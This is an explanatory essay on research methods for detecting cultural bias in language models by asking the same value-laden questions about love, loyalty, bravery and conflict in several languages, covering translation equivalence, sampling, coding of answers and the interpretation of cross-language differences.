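# Probing cultural assumptions in language models by asking universal human questions in several languages

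## What the method asks and what it is meant to reveal

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people in most countries now ask them for advice in their own languages, often about private life. That advice can rest on cultural assumptions, which are views of what is normal or good that an answer takes for granted but people elsewhere might not share. One way to look for these assumptions is to write a question about something every society deals with, ask the same model that question in several languages, and compare the answers. The fixed question, or set of questions, is called a probe, and the language it is asked in is the prompt language.

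A researcher might ask a model whether a couple should marry if her parents are against it (love), what you owe a friend who has broken the law (loyalty), whether it is brave to contradict your boss in front of others (bravery), and how two brothers who both want their late father's house should settle the dispute (conflict). Nobody can look up the right answers to these questions, so the model's answers have to rely on some view of how people should live.

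In an invented example, someone asks about the friend in English, Chinese and Arabic. The English answer recommends urging him to confess and keeping one's distance if he refuses, while the Chinese and Arabic answers put standing by him and his family first. The asker would conclude that the model gives different views of friendship to different readers. If all three answers gave the English advice, the asker might suspect that Arabic and Chinese speakers were getting another culture's morals in their own languages. An Asia Times article describes a case like the second. A friend of the writer asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute and got flawless Indonesian prose with what the writer took to be American advice: put your own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who ignore your boundaries. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but it fairly illustrates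 what worries people. In an MIT Sloan summary, a researcher voices the larger fear that such answers slowly pull speakers of many languages towards the norms of the dominant cultures.

A writer for the magazine The Argument tested the idea more deliberately, with 15 questions that human translators put into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Some came directly from the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of values in dozens of countries, and others were phrased as requests for advice. The writer suspected that a program that learns mainly from text might express different priorities in different languages.

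### How a model comes to an answer

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text, the corpus, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The model can't look things up in the corpus after training, but its numbers hold a vast record of which words tend to go together. If Arabic texts describe friends differently from English texts, that record can preserve the difference.

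Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jill Walker Rettberg (2022), in *ChatGPT is multilingual but monocultural, and it's learning your values*, describes this process for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People wrote examples of good answers for the model to learn from. Labellers then rated the model's own answers, and a second model learned to predict which answers people would prefer. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the work and described the result as aligned with the contractors' values and leaning towards those of English speakers.

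When a user asks something, the model gives every possible next token a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens. T, the temperature, sets how strongly the model favours the tokens with the highest scores. A token that scores one point above another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at T = 1 and 4.2 times as likely at T = 0.7. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this sampling, the same question can get different answers in the same language, so a difference between one English answer and one Arabic answer may be due to chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, guarded against this by wording each survey question in four ways, drawing five answers to each wording at a temperature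 of 0.7, and taking the majority answer.

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 release, and Arabic of 0.65%. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, gives 4.99% for Simplified Chinese in an earlier 2026 release. It also puts the number of speakers at 1.1 billion for Chinese, 370 million for Arabic and at least 1.5 billion for English. On those figures, English has about six times as many pages per speaker as Chinese and over fifteen times as many as Arabic. These ratios are rough because pages differ in length and language-identification software probably undercounts some languages that do not use the Latin alphabet.

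Developers can change the proportions of languages in the training data. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it in languages other than English. The post-training data covers only 149 languages, so most of the model's languages appear only in pretraining. Few developers document their data this openly. Even those who let anyone download their models often publish little about the corpus beyond its size. A major reason people probe models is that they cannot read the training texts.

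Text in a language no longer comes only from its speakers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. A model trained on those pages learns partly from the output of earlier models.

### Why these themes

This kind of probe needs a theme that people everywhere recognise. If the question about the friend made no sense in one of the languages, the asker would learn very little from a strange answer in that language.

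The broadest evidence comes from Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that seven kinds of behaviour should count as good in every culture: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours (and injuries), being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. They searched the accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, in an archive of ethnographies, which anthropologists write after living in a society. They extracted 962 observations from 3,460 relevant paragraphs in which one of the seven was considered morally good or bad, and in 961 of these it was considered good. The exception was in Chuuk, in the Pacific, where one ethnographer recorded admiration for people who steal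 openly, because it shows that they fear nobody.

The support is uneven across the themes, though. Praise for helping one's group, which in this study includes keeping up friendships, appeared in 44 of the 60 societies, and praise for bravery in 32. Praise for dividing a disputed resource, the closest of the seven to the case of the brothers and their house, appeared in only nine. Curry and colleagues attributed the gaps mostly to what ethnographers happened to record, and they found no society that condemned any of the seven. Their coding rule also made positive results more likely, since it counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" as approval. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment printed with the article, was unsure what finding would refute the theory. Someone designing a probe doesn't have to settle that dispute, because they need only the counts.

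*A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love* (Jankowiak and Fischer, 1992) tested the common belief that romantic love was a European invention. It defined romantic love as intense attraction that idealises the other person, in an erotic context, with some expectation that it will last. Jankowiak and Fischer searched ethnographies and folklore for any of five signs, including love songs, accounts of longing, and elopement out of mutual affection, and found at least one in 147 of 166 societies (88.5%). The true figure is probably higher, because in 18 of the other 19 societies the ethnographers mentioned affairs without exploring the motives. Only one ethnographer distinguished love from lust and said that love was absent. But a single folktale was enough to count a society as having romantic love, and the count doesn't measure how many people there fall in love or whether anyone considers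 it a good reason to marry.

Both studies establish universal themes but not universal answers, as their authors acknowledge. Jankowiak and Fischer suspected that romantic love is more frequent in some societies than in others, and noted that little was known about how its style differs. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly a society held a value, but their impression was that societies ranked the same values differently. For example, some put family before group while others did the reverse, and a duty of revenge was overwhelming in one place but gave way to group harmony in another. They also came across 18 cases in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them between family and group.

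If cultures differ mainly in how they rank values, the difference should appear in answers to questions that set one value against another. The question about the friend sets loyalty against respect for authority, so a model has to put one of them first or find some way around the choice. "Is loyalty good?" is less useful for a probe because it will get a yes in any language.

### Two starting points in 2022

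*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) was the first systematic test of whether models reproduce such differences. Its three models, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, were small by present standards and could not hold a conversation, but they could fill in a missing word, so the researchers rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap. One item said that having enough time for personal or home life is ___, and the score was the log-probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant". They did this for 24 questions from management scholar Geert Hofstede's survey and for most topics in the World Values Survey, then machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, from Romanian to Korean. Each language stood for one country, so they chose languages whose speakers live mostly in one place. This ruled out English and Arabic,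 and Chinese was also not included.

The scores varied by language. On the World Values Survey questions, between 42% and 51% of country pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But the scores did not correlate significantly with either survey's results for those countries on any topic, though with 13 countries only a strong correlation could have reached significance. The models' results also differed from each other. mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, yet their rankings of the 13 countries on questions of religion correlated at 0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Because much the same source of text produced two different sets of "values", it is hard to infer a culture's values from a model.

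Rettberg, a professor of digital culture in Norway, took a different approach in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. She reasoned from published facts about its training and her own use of it, and did not compare its answers across languages. She was surprised by how well it answered in Norwegian but thought the fluency was misleading, and she called the chatbot "multilingual but monocultural". She argued that because its training text was overwhelmingly English, most of what it wrote about Norway was probably translated from English sources. It also fell back on American forms such as the short school essay and the self-help list.

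Arora and colleagues thought a model should pick up the values in each language's texts, and called it unexpected when the model's values did not match the surveys. Rettberg's account implies instead that a model would pick up little from most languages, because one language's texts supply the values for all the others.

### From the answers back to the texts

Most work of this kind relies on the inference that if a model's answers differ by language, its training texts differ by culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues state this openly. They noticed that models respond differently to similar questions in different languages, and hypothesised that the root cause is the training data, which holds different and sometimes conflicting "knowledge" in each language. If this inference holds, a few questions can expose corpus bias, a lean towards the views of some groups over others, without anyone examining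 the corpus.

This inference holds only if a language stands for a culture and the people of that culture write mainly in that language. AlKhamissi and colleagues list both as working assumptions and note exceptions to them. French text comes from Senegal as well as France, and Egyptians sometimes post their opinions in English. The model must also draw mostly on Arabic text when it answers in Arabic, which Rettberg doubted. Finally, the difference between answers must not come from anything else, such as the wording of the translation, post-training or chance in sampling.

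Probability theory makes the last condition exact. A difference between the answers supports the hypothesis that the texts in the two languages carry different values only to the extent that such a difference is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the answers would differ 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true, and 60% of the time if it were false, because of translation slips and chance. Seeing a difference would then multiply the odds of the hypothesis by only 1.5. Identical answers are ambiguous too, because the texts may carry the same values or the English text may have outweighed the rest.

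### Two standards for calling an answer biased

Even if we knew why a model's answers differ between languages, people would disagree about whether the difference is a fault. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models in eleven languages, describes two perspectives from earlier research without choosing between them. Under the consistency standard, a model should give the same answer in every language. Under the local-match standard, its answer in a language should resemble what speakers of that language say. If Egyptians and Americans disagree about the friend who broke the law, a model that gives both the same advice meets the consistency standard but not the local-match standard.

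Consistency across languages and agreement with local opinion are both reasonable standards. A woman who speaks both Arabic and English would be right to find it odd if a model's advice on whether to defy her parents depended on which language she used. But a model can easily be consistent by giving one country's opinions in every language, and an Indonesian who gets Californian advice in good Indonesian has reason to complain even if the model meets this standard. Matching local opinion also has a drawback, because it rewards a model for repeating whatever most people say. Arora and colleagues wanted models to reflect local values better, but still warned that some of those values harm part of the population.

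The standards also need different evidence. Checking consistency requires only the model's answers, but checking local match also requires people's answers. Researchers usually take these from the World Values Survey, as Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) do for civic and moral judgments in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They then have to choose a country to represent each language. For Arabic they might choose Egypt, Morocco or Saudi Arabia, and the score may change with the choice. A model could also match Arabic speakers poorly even if it reproduces its Arabic texts faithfully, because the texts may not represent those speakers. Arora and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's editors and people with internet access are unrepresentative of their countries, and that people express themselves differently online and to a pollster.

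## Whether a translated question is still the same question

If a model answers a question differently in English and Chinese, the first check is whether the two versions mean the same thing. A translator has to pick a word for "love" or "loyalty", and the candidates in another language rarely mean exactly what the English word does. A small difference would matter little in a question about train times, but it can decide the answer to a question about values, where the aim is to learn what loyalty requires according to the model's answers.

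### Words for love, loyalty, bravery and conflict

English speakers use "love" for husbands, sisters and ice cream. In Oxford University Press's *What does he mean by 'I love you?'* (2014), a Spanish linguist recalls that she liked hearing "I love you" from her American husband but didn't know what he meant by it, because Spanish speakers use a different verb for things they merely enjoy. For people they have two main verbs, *querer* (which also means "to want") and *amar*. Alonso Saralegui and Mavrou (2018), in *Percepciones sobre el significado emocional y las lenguas preferidas*, note that "te amo" can sound artificial in Spain, where the usual phrase is "te quiero", while the Italian "ti amo" sounds natural. A first-person article from the Association for Psychological Science instead describes "te quiero" as what you say when you care about someone but aren't ready for "I love you",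 which is closer to usage in much of Latin America. So if you ask a model in Spanish whether three months is too soon to say "te amo", the question is about timing in some Latin American countries, but in Spain it is also partly about whether the phrase sounds artificial.

A bilingual checker may feel the emotional weight of a question more strongly in one language than in the other. Dewaele (2008), in *The emotional weight of "I love you" in multilinguals' languages*, surveyed 1,459 multilingual adults with 77 first languages between them. Most felt the phrase most strongly in their first language.

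Japanese divides love differently, into *koi* and *ai*. Iima (2017), an editor of the Sanseido dictionary, explains in *What's the difference between "romance" and "love"?* that the dictionary's sixth edition defined *koi* as an unfulfilled feeling: liking someone, wanting to meet them, wanting to be with them forever. It would be a bit odd to say you feel *koi* for the wife you live with. *Ai* is cherishing and wanting to protect, and you can feel it for a thing as well as a person. If a probe asks whether love is enough for a marriage, translating "love" as *koi* makes the question about longing, while *ai* makes it about devotion. A sensible person might answer no to the first version and yes to the second.

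Modern Japanese also has *ren'ai*, which joins the two characters. Butel (2012), in *Loving Couples for a Modern Nation*, describes how reformers of the 1880s and 1890s struggled to translate the English word "love" while campaigning for marriages of choice. In 1891 the journalist Tokutomi Sohō contrasted respectable *ai* with Western *ren'ai* and doubted that *ren'ai* was moral. That year the reformer Iwamoto Yoshiharu published a story about a young woman who refuses the husband her family has found. She wants a man for whom she can feel *keiai*, respectful love, and who will feel *ai* for her. Her love and his have different names because *ai* had once meant a superior's protection of an inferior. It is now hard to ask in Japanese about marrying for love against the parents' wishes without using a word from that debate. Shared characters don't help a translator much either, since 愛人 generally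 means a wife in Chinese and an unofficial lover in Japanese (Butel 2012).

"Loyalty" could be translated into Chinese as *zhong* (忠) or *yi* (義). In *When Zhong 忠 Does Not Mean "Loyalty"*, Goldin (2008) writes that people today understand *zhong* as the upright service that underlings give their lords or employers. He argues that in texts from before the third century BCE it often meant something closer to "treating people right", and a ruler could be *zhong* to his subjects. Sung, in *Zhong in the Analects with Insights into Loyalty*, examines the 16 passages in the collected sayings of Confucius that use the word. In these passages, *zhong* describes how to treat people in general, and much of this concerns honest advice. For example, Confucius tells a student to advise friends in a *zhong* manner and to stop if they won't listen. Over the following centuries, the word's meaning narrowed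 towards loyalty to the ruler. *Yi* on its own means what is right, but the everyday compound *yiqi* means making sacrifices to stand by your friends.

An English translator could use "loyalty" for three Chinese concepts that suggest different responses to a friend who has broken the law. *Yiqi* suggests protecting him. *Zhong* as Confucius used it suggests telling him plainly that he has done wrong, and *zhong* towards the state might mean reporting him.

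Ordinary dictionary senses are enough to show the problem for questions about bravery and conflict. German has *Mut* for the nerve to do something risky, *Tapferkeit* for holding firm in battle or pain, and *Zivilcourage* for standing up for your convictions in front of others. *Zivilcourage* fits the employee who contradicts the boss, but it is a term of praise, so a question that uses it suggests part of the answer. The French wish each other "bon courage" before a long day at work, where no danger is involved.

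"Conflict" in English can mean a war, a lawsuit, a family row or a divided mind. A Chinese translator would have to choose between *chongtu*, an open clash, *jiufen*, a dispute over a claim such as property, and *maodun*, which covers both logical contradiction and friction between people who have to go on living together. In the case of the two brothers and their father's house, *jiufen* suggests mediators and courts, while *maodun* suggests a relationship in need of repair. An English speaker could get the same two kinds of advice by asking about "a property dispute" or "trouble between my brothers".

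### How far emotion words differ across languages

Striking examples like these are easy to pick, so a count across many languages is useful. Jackson, Watts and colleagues compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019). Their evidence was colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. Persian speakers use *ænduh* for both grief and regret, while speakers of one dialect of Dargwa, in the Caucasus, use *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Languages tend to use the same word for concepts that their speakers find similar, so the researchers inferred that grief was closer to regret in Persian and closer to anxiety in the Dargwa dialect. For each of 20 language families, they built a network that linked concepts more strongly the more often they shared a word, then used an algorithm to sort the concepts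 into clusters.

The index for comparing language families is 1 when two families cluster the emotion concepts identically and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The average was 0.09, or 0.22 in a stricter set of comparisons that had beaten chance. The same procedure gave 0.35 and 0.41 for colour words, so general flaws in the dictionaries probably don't explain the low figures for emotions. Anger was close to envy in one family of the Caucasus but close to hate and pride in the Austronesian family, which stretches from Madagascar to Polynesia. Language families spoken closer together had somewhat more similar clusters, which fits a history of borrowing and common descent.

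The language families did share a broad structure. Two hundred online raters scored the emotion concepts on six dimensions, and pleasantness best predicted the clusters in 13 of the 19 families that could be analyzed. Activation, meaning how worked up the body gets, was the best predictor in the other six. A single word rarely covered both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion, though some Austronesian languages use one word for love and pity.

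Jackson and colleagues compared language families, so their figures don't measure the distance between Spanish and English, which are both Indo-European. A shared word is also weak evidence about what people feel. English speakers say they love both ice cream and their spouses, but they don't feel the same way about them. The result is still a rough guide for translators. The word they choose for love will nearly always be pleasant, but the emotions closest to it in meaning may be quite different from those in the original language.

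The linguist Anna Wierzbicka goes further, arguing that English emotion words like "anger" and "sadness" package situations, thoughts and feelings in a way particular to English. On her view, a researcher who asks whether all peoples feel anger is looking for an English category in other cultures. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, quote a broader version of this argument that she wrote with Cliff Goddard. Goddard and Wierzbicka object that biologists who posit a universal sense of right and wrong overlook that many languages, including European ones, lack precise equivalents of "right" and "wrong". They propose restating meanings in a few dozen very simple words, such as "good", "want" and "feel", which they believe every language has. A question about loyalty might become "Someone did something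 bad. This person is your friend. What is it good for you to do?"

One reply comes from GRID, the project on emotion words that the Spanish linguist works on. For each of 24 emotion terms, its researchers asked speakers of 23 languages in 27 countries how someone in that state sees events, what the body does, and what the face shows. The resulting profiles correlated highly across languages, for shame and guilt as well as for fear and anger, and the linguist concluded that the meanings are fairly similar. If so, the Spanish translation of "anger" means much the same as the English word.

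That seems right, but profiles can correlate highly just because pleasant words differ from unpleasant ones everywhere, and probing for cultural assumptions requires finer differences. GRID found some of those too. Spanish *desesperación* refers to a more agitated state than English "despair". Northern Italians typically feel *orgoglio* (pride) about what they have done themselves, while southerners can also feel it about what their relatives have done.

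In the Italian case, the southern use of *orgoglio* seems to reflect both the word's meaning there and a view about families. Anyone who insists on perfectly matched meanings before comparing answers might therefore throw out some of the cultural difference they are looking for.

### How survey researchers check a translation

Pollsters met this problem long before language models existed. They want measurement equivalence, the condition that a question measures the same thing in each language, so that they can compare the scores. A common way to make this precise is to write a person's score x on a question as

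x = τ + λθ + e

Here θ is the attitude the researcher wants to measure, such as how much the person values loyalty. λ is how strongly the score depends on that attitude, τ is the expected score for someone whose θ is zero, and e is noise. Researchers estimate these numbers from many people's answers to several related questions. If λ is the same in two languages, they can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age. To compare averages, they also need τ to be the same. Suppose English and Chinese speakers both have an average θ of 2, and λ is 1 in both languages, but the Chinese word for loyalty is more flattering and raises τ from 1 to 2. The average scores will be 3 and 4, and the gap will look like a difference in values.

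This test doesn't transfer to a single model. Fifty people differ in how much they value loyalty, but fifty answers from one model to the same prompt differ because of random token sampling. A researcher can use questions that passed the test with people, but they may not work the same way on a model.

Checks on the text of the question carry over more easily. In back-translation, one person translates the question and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. If the result differs from the original, one of the translations may be wrong. The method catches slips, but it can miss a difference in meaning between two words that translators routinely use for each other, such as *zhong* and "loyalty".

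That kind of mismatch is easier to expose when two people translate the question separately and then discuss where they differ. If one has written *zhongcheng* (the usual modern compound for loyalty) and the other *yiqi*, they learn that the English was ambiguous. The 13 machine translations in the study by Arora and colleagues did not reveal such ambiguities. Researchers can also keep both versions and put each to the model, which takes little extra work. AlKhamissi and colleagues used four wordings per question for a related purpose, but here the wordings should cover the different senses of the word.

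Anchoring scenarios are fixed cases that respondents rate along with the case of interest, to show how they use the answer scale. In an invented example, English and Chinese speakers both give 3 out of 5 for bravery to an employee who corrects her boss in a meeting. The English speakers give 1 to a customer who returns a faulty kettle and 5 to a man who enters a burning house, while the Chinese speakers give 3 and 5. Despite her identical scores, the employee ranks well above the customer in English and level with the customer in Chinese. A researcher can run the same check on a model. The check depends on people or models understanding the anchoring scenarios the same way in both languages, so these need careful translation too.

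A more direct approach is to leave out the difficult words. Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CULEMO*, citing earlier findings that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and that about half of a set of machine translations from English into Chinese failed to preserve the original emotion. They wrote 400 questions of the form "How would you feel if...?", without any emotion words, and ran them through Google Translate. Native speakers had to correct only a few, such as those where the Amharic had the wrong gender or expression of time. But the answers still came from a fixed list of emotions: joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The guidelines for the human annotators put shame under guilt and love under joy. So some of the translation problem moved from the questions to the answer options, which the researchers also translated to test models in other languages.

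None of these checks measures how large the effect on a model's answers is. That requires experiments, such as one on the morals that models draw from translated stories.

### A correct translation with a different correct answer

Mizumoto and colleagues' own study concerns the phrase "know how to", which seems to have nothing to do with culture. It builds on an earlier survey by Mizumoto that used philosophers' test cases. In one case, somebody who has never skied studies textbooks and videos about skiing. Only 19% of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68% of Japanese speakers. In another, somebody gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. 79% of English speakers said that this person knows how to sing well, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers.

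To check the translation, the researchers passed sentences with "know how to" and the Japanese equivalents back and forth through the translation service DeepL and through ChatGPT, five times each. The main constructions reliably came back unchanged. Two professional translators had also checked the wording of the earlier survey. By normal standards, the English and Japanese questions were the same, yet most people asked in one language said yes and most people asked in the other said no.

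Between June and September 2024, the researchers presented the cases to four chatbots, asking for a yes or no and starting a new chat each time. They asked about each case five times, and five more times if the answers varied.

| Share or number answering "yes" | Skiing, English | Skiing, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
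| Claude 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

ChatGPT and Claude met the consistency standard here by answering no throughout, but this meant they disagreed with most Japanese speakers on skiing and most English speakers on singing. Microsoft's Copilot changed its answer with the language and agreed with the majority of speakers each time. It did not do so in a parallel case about swimming, where it answered no in Japanese.

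Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4o, so a difference in pretraining text cannot explain why they disagreed. Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the two companies' later training, although hidden instructions or Copilot's settings could also have caused it. The chatbots were 2024 versions, each tested only a few times, so the counts are a poor guide to current systems, and the argument depends more on the human figures.

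Suppose a man has read ski manuals but would fall if he tried to ski. A model might answer in English that he doesn't know how to ski, and in Japanese that he does. Both answers are consistent with the same facts about him. An earlier linguistic analysis found that the Japanese phrase concerns how one ought to do something, while the English phrase leans towards being able to do it. If that is right, both answers are correct, and giving the same answer in both languages would misuse one of them.

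Mizumoto and colleagues think the difference isn't cultural, because the gap runs in opposite directions for skiing and singing, and they say culture could produce that only through two large, opposing effects. But a single attitude, that knowledge has to come from study, would lead people to credit the reader with knowledge and deny it to the singer. Asking bilingual people in both languages would help separate the cultural explanation from the linguistic one, since they have the same upbringing whichever version they answer.

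When the researchers pointed out that its answers differed by language, Copilot agreed that they were inconsistent but did not consistently revise them in the same direction. Gemini defended both answers three times, only in Japanese. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer was more useful. Copilot answered no in Japanese to an easy case about solving a puzzle, but its explanation showed that it had misunderstood the question. Anyone comparing only the yes-or-no answers would have counted this as a difference between languages.

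### Asking "What is loyalty?" in Chinese

Suppose someone wants to ask a model "What is loyalty?" in English and Chinese. One translator writes *Shenme shi zhongcheng?* (什么是忠诚？), using the first equivalent in most dictionaries. Another sees that the rest of the probe is about friends and writes *Shenme shi yiqi?* (什么是义气？). Both choices are defensible. *Zhongcheng* is the standard word and can describe loyalty to a friend or a spouse, though it more readily brings to mind a country, a cause or an employer. *Yiqi* is the quality Chinese speakers would praise in someone who stood by a friend.

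A model that knew English and Chinese perfectly and favoured no culture's values would explain each word as its speakers use it. It would describe "loyalty" as faithfulness to people, groups or principles, and *zhongcheng* as steadfast devotion, with service to one's country or employer among the main examples. It would describe *yiqi* as sharing a friend's risks, perhaps citing the sworn brothers of the classical novels and warning that people sometimes cover up crimes in its name.

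An asker who translated "loyalty" as *zhongcheng* might report that the model treats loyalty as duty to authority when it answers in Chinese. With *yiqi*, the same asker might report that the model puts friends before the law. These findings conflict, and neither shows a cultural bias in the model, because each answer only reflects the meaning of the word used. Back-translation wouldn't settle which word to use. *Zhongcheng* comes back as "loyalty", while *yiqi* may come back as "loyalty" or "brotherhood", so the check favours *zhongcheng*, arguably the worse word for a question about friends.

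A better comparison would split the English question as well. The asker could ask separately what loyalty to an employer or a country requires and what loyalty between friends requires, then compare each answer with the one for its nearer Chinese counterpart. If the two English answers differ from each other in the same way as the two Chinese ones, the choice of word probably explains the original gap. If the English answer about friends still differs from the answer about *yiqi*, some of the gap remains unexplained.

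Researchers can also replace the word "loyalty" with a case in which a close friend has stolen money from his employer and the police ask you where he is. The translator still has to make choices, because *pengyou*, the ordinary Mandarin word for a friend, can also cover an acquaintance. But "a friend you have known since school" is much easier to translate than "loyalty".

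## Free answers to the same question in several languages

A researcher can ask a model about the friend who stole from his employer without giving it a list of options or a scale. The model replies with a few paragraphs of advice, and the researcher has to decide what view they express. People use chatbots in much the same way, and a free answer can include something no questionnaire would have listed, such as going to the police with the friend. However, two readers may disagree about what an answer recommends.

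### Asking the question

The researcher writes the question, translates it, asks the model many times in each language, sorts the answers into categories and compares the results.

Real requests are a good source of questions. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) started from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They filtered out programming errors and near-duplicates, grouped the remaining English questions by similarity, and used the groups to write 20 requests for advice meant to be free of cultural information. One of the 20 still mentions a house that costs "75lacks". The lakh is an Indian unit of 100,000, so the request suggests an Indian asker in every language.

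Won and Hu (2026) automated the translation check in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. For each question and language, a translation program produced 32 candidates and translated each one back into English four times. Won and Hu took the five candidates whose back-translations were most similar to the original on average, then kept the one whose back-translations varied least. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, the results averaged 0.928, ranging from 0.876 for Japanese to 0.976 for Spanish. Because the Japanese score was lower, translation could account for part of any difference between the Japanese and Spanish answers.

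Each repetition needs a fresh conversation, because a model's answers tend to stay consistent with what came earlier in the conversation. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, also kept the other conditions fixed. She used one version of Claude, sent every prompt through the developer's programming interface without background instructions, and collected all the answers within a week to limit the chance that an update would be mistaken for a difference between languages. A chat app is less suitable because it may add its own instructions or draw on earlier conversations.

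### Coding the answers

Coding an answer means assigning it to a category. For the question about the friend, the categories might be "protect him", "urge him to confess", "report him" and "takes no side", plus one for refusals. It's best to fix the categories before reading the answers, because researchers who have already noticed a difference may be tempted to draw the categories around it.

An expert who reads all the languages can notice things that nobody thought to list, including what an answer leaves out. But the expert can also see which language an answer is in, and may therefore find the national character they expect. Baluta, who assessed language proficiency for the US government for 12 years, gave Claude the ambiguous message "They said it would be better if we didn't come" and asked what to do. The German answers asked for more information in all three runs, which she attributes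 to a German preference for precision. In her results section, the Spanish answers pick one interpretation without saying so and go straight to advice, but in her discussion section they lay out several interpretations and ask for more context. A second reader might have caught this discrepancy, and Baluta lists the lack of one as a limitation.

When two people code the same answers, researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

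κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of answers on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70% of answers and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.4. Moral reasoning in free text appears hard to code consistently. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) obtained kappas of 0.41 and 0.37 for two features of the moral reasoning in models' answers. Both were below the study plan's minimum, so Powdthavee could not run the planned comparison.

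A model judge, a second language model that scores or classifies the answers, can process thousands of them cheaply, but its reliability depends heavily on the category. In *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions from Reddit, and two people then checked the judge's labels on 150 answers for each of four coding tasks. Both people accepted every label for whether an answer claimed a personal history. One accepted 51% of the labels for whether an answer stayed relevant to the question, and the other accepted 73%. The judge also labeled whether an answer was written from a cultural insider's perspective. One person accepted 75% of its "insider" labels, and the other accepted all of them. Nearly all the answers were in English, so these figures don't show how reliable a judge is across several languages.

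When comparing languages, the pattern of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a judge correctly labels a share s of the answers that put family first, and wrongly gives the same label to a share f of the others. If s and f are the same in both languages, the gap it reports is (s − f) times the true gap. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. If the error rates differ by language, the judge can report a gap where none exists. For example, if half the answers in each language put family first, and the judge recognises 90% of them in English but only 70% in Chinese, without mislabelling any others, it will report 45% and 35%. Translating everything into English first hides the original language from the judge, but the translator's choices can affect the labels. The safest check is for people to code a sample from every language without seeing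 the judge's labels.

Text embeddings do away with categories. A program turns each answer into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar matters get similar lists, and compares two answers a and b by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Embeddings tend to capture the topic of a text better than its stance. "Tell the police where your friend is" and "Don't tell the police where your friend is" give opposite advice, but they would probably score high because they share nearly all their words.

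Similarity scores can also reflect the languages themselves. *One world, one opinion?* (2024) used cosine similarity to compare models' answers about which people deserve veneration. For every model, the answers in European languages clustered together, while those in Asian languages were further from that cluster. Languages with similar vocabularies also tended to agree more. Speakers of related languages are often neighbours with a shared history, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from having the same heroes and how much from having similar words. Baluta used a cruder measure, based on shared sequences of letters, and found that French answers were closer to the English ones (0.189) than German answers were (0.121). She attributes this to the Latin vocabulary that French and English share, so the difference is not evidence that Claude's French advice was more Anglo-American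 than its German advice.

### Differences within one language

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a model puts family before the law. She writes two versions of the question: "Should I tell the police where my brother is?" and "The police are looking for my brother. What should I do?" She translates both into Chinese, asks each version ten times, and counts the answers that put family first.

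| Wording | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Second | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Both | 9 of 20 (45%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The 20-point difference between the languages may not be cultural, because the two English wordings differ by 30 points, and no difference between English and Chinese texts can explain that. She would have reported a gap of 30 points between the languages if she had used only the first wording, and 10 if she had used only the second. A study has to compare variation between languages with variation within one language, because a gap smaller than rewording can produce is weak evidence of a cultural difference.

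She could also compare each Chinese question with the English one it translates. Chinese is ahead in both pairs, which is mildly encouraging, but chance alone would put the same language ahead in both pairs half the time.

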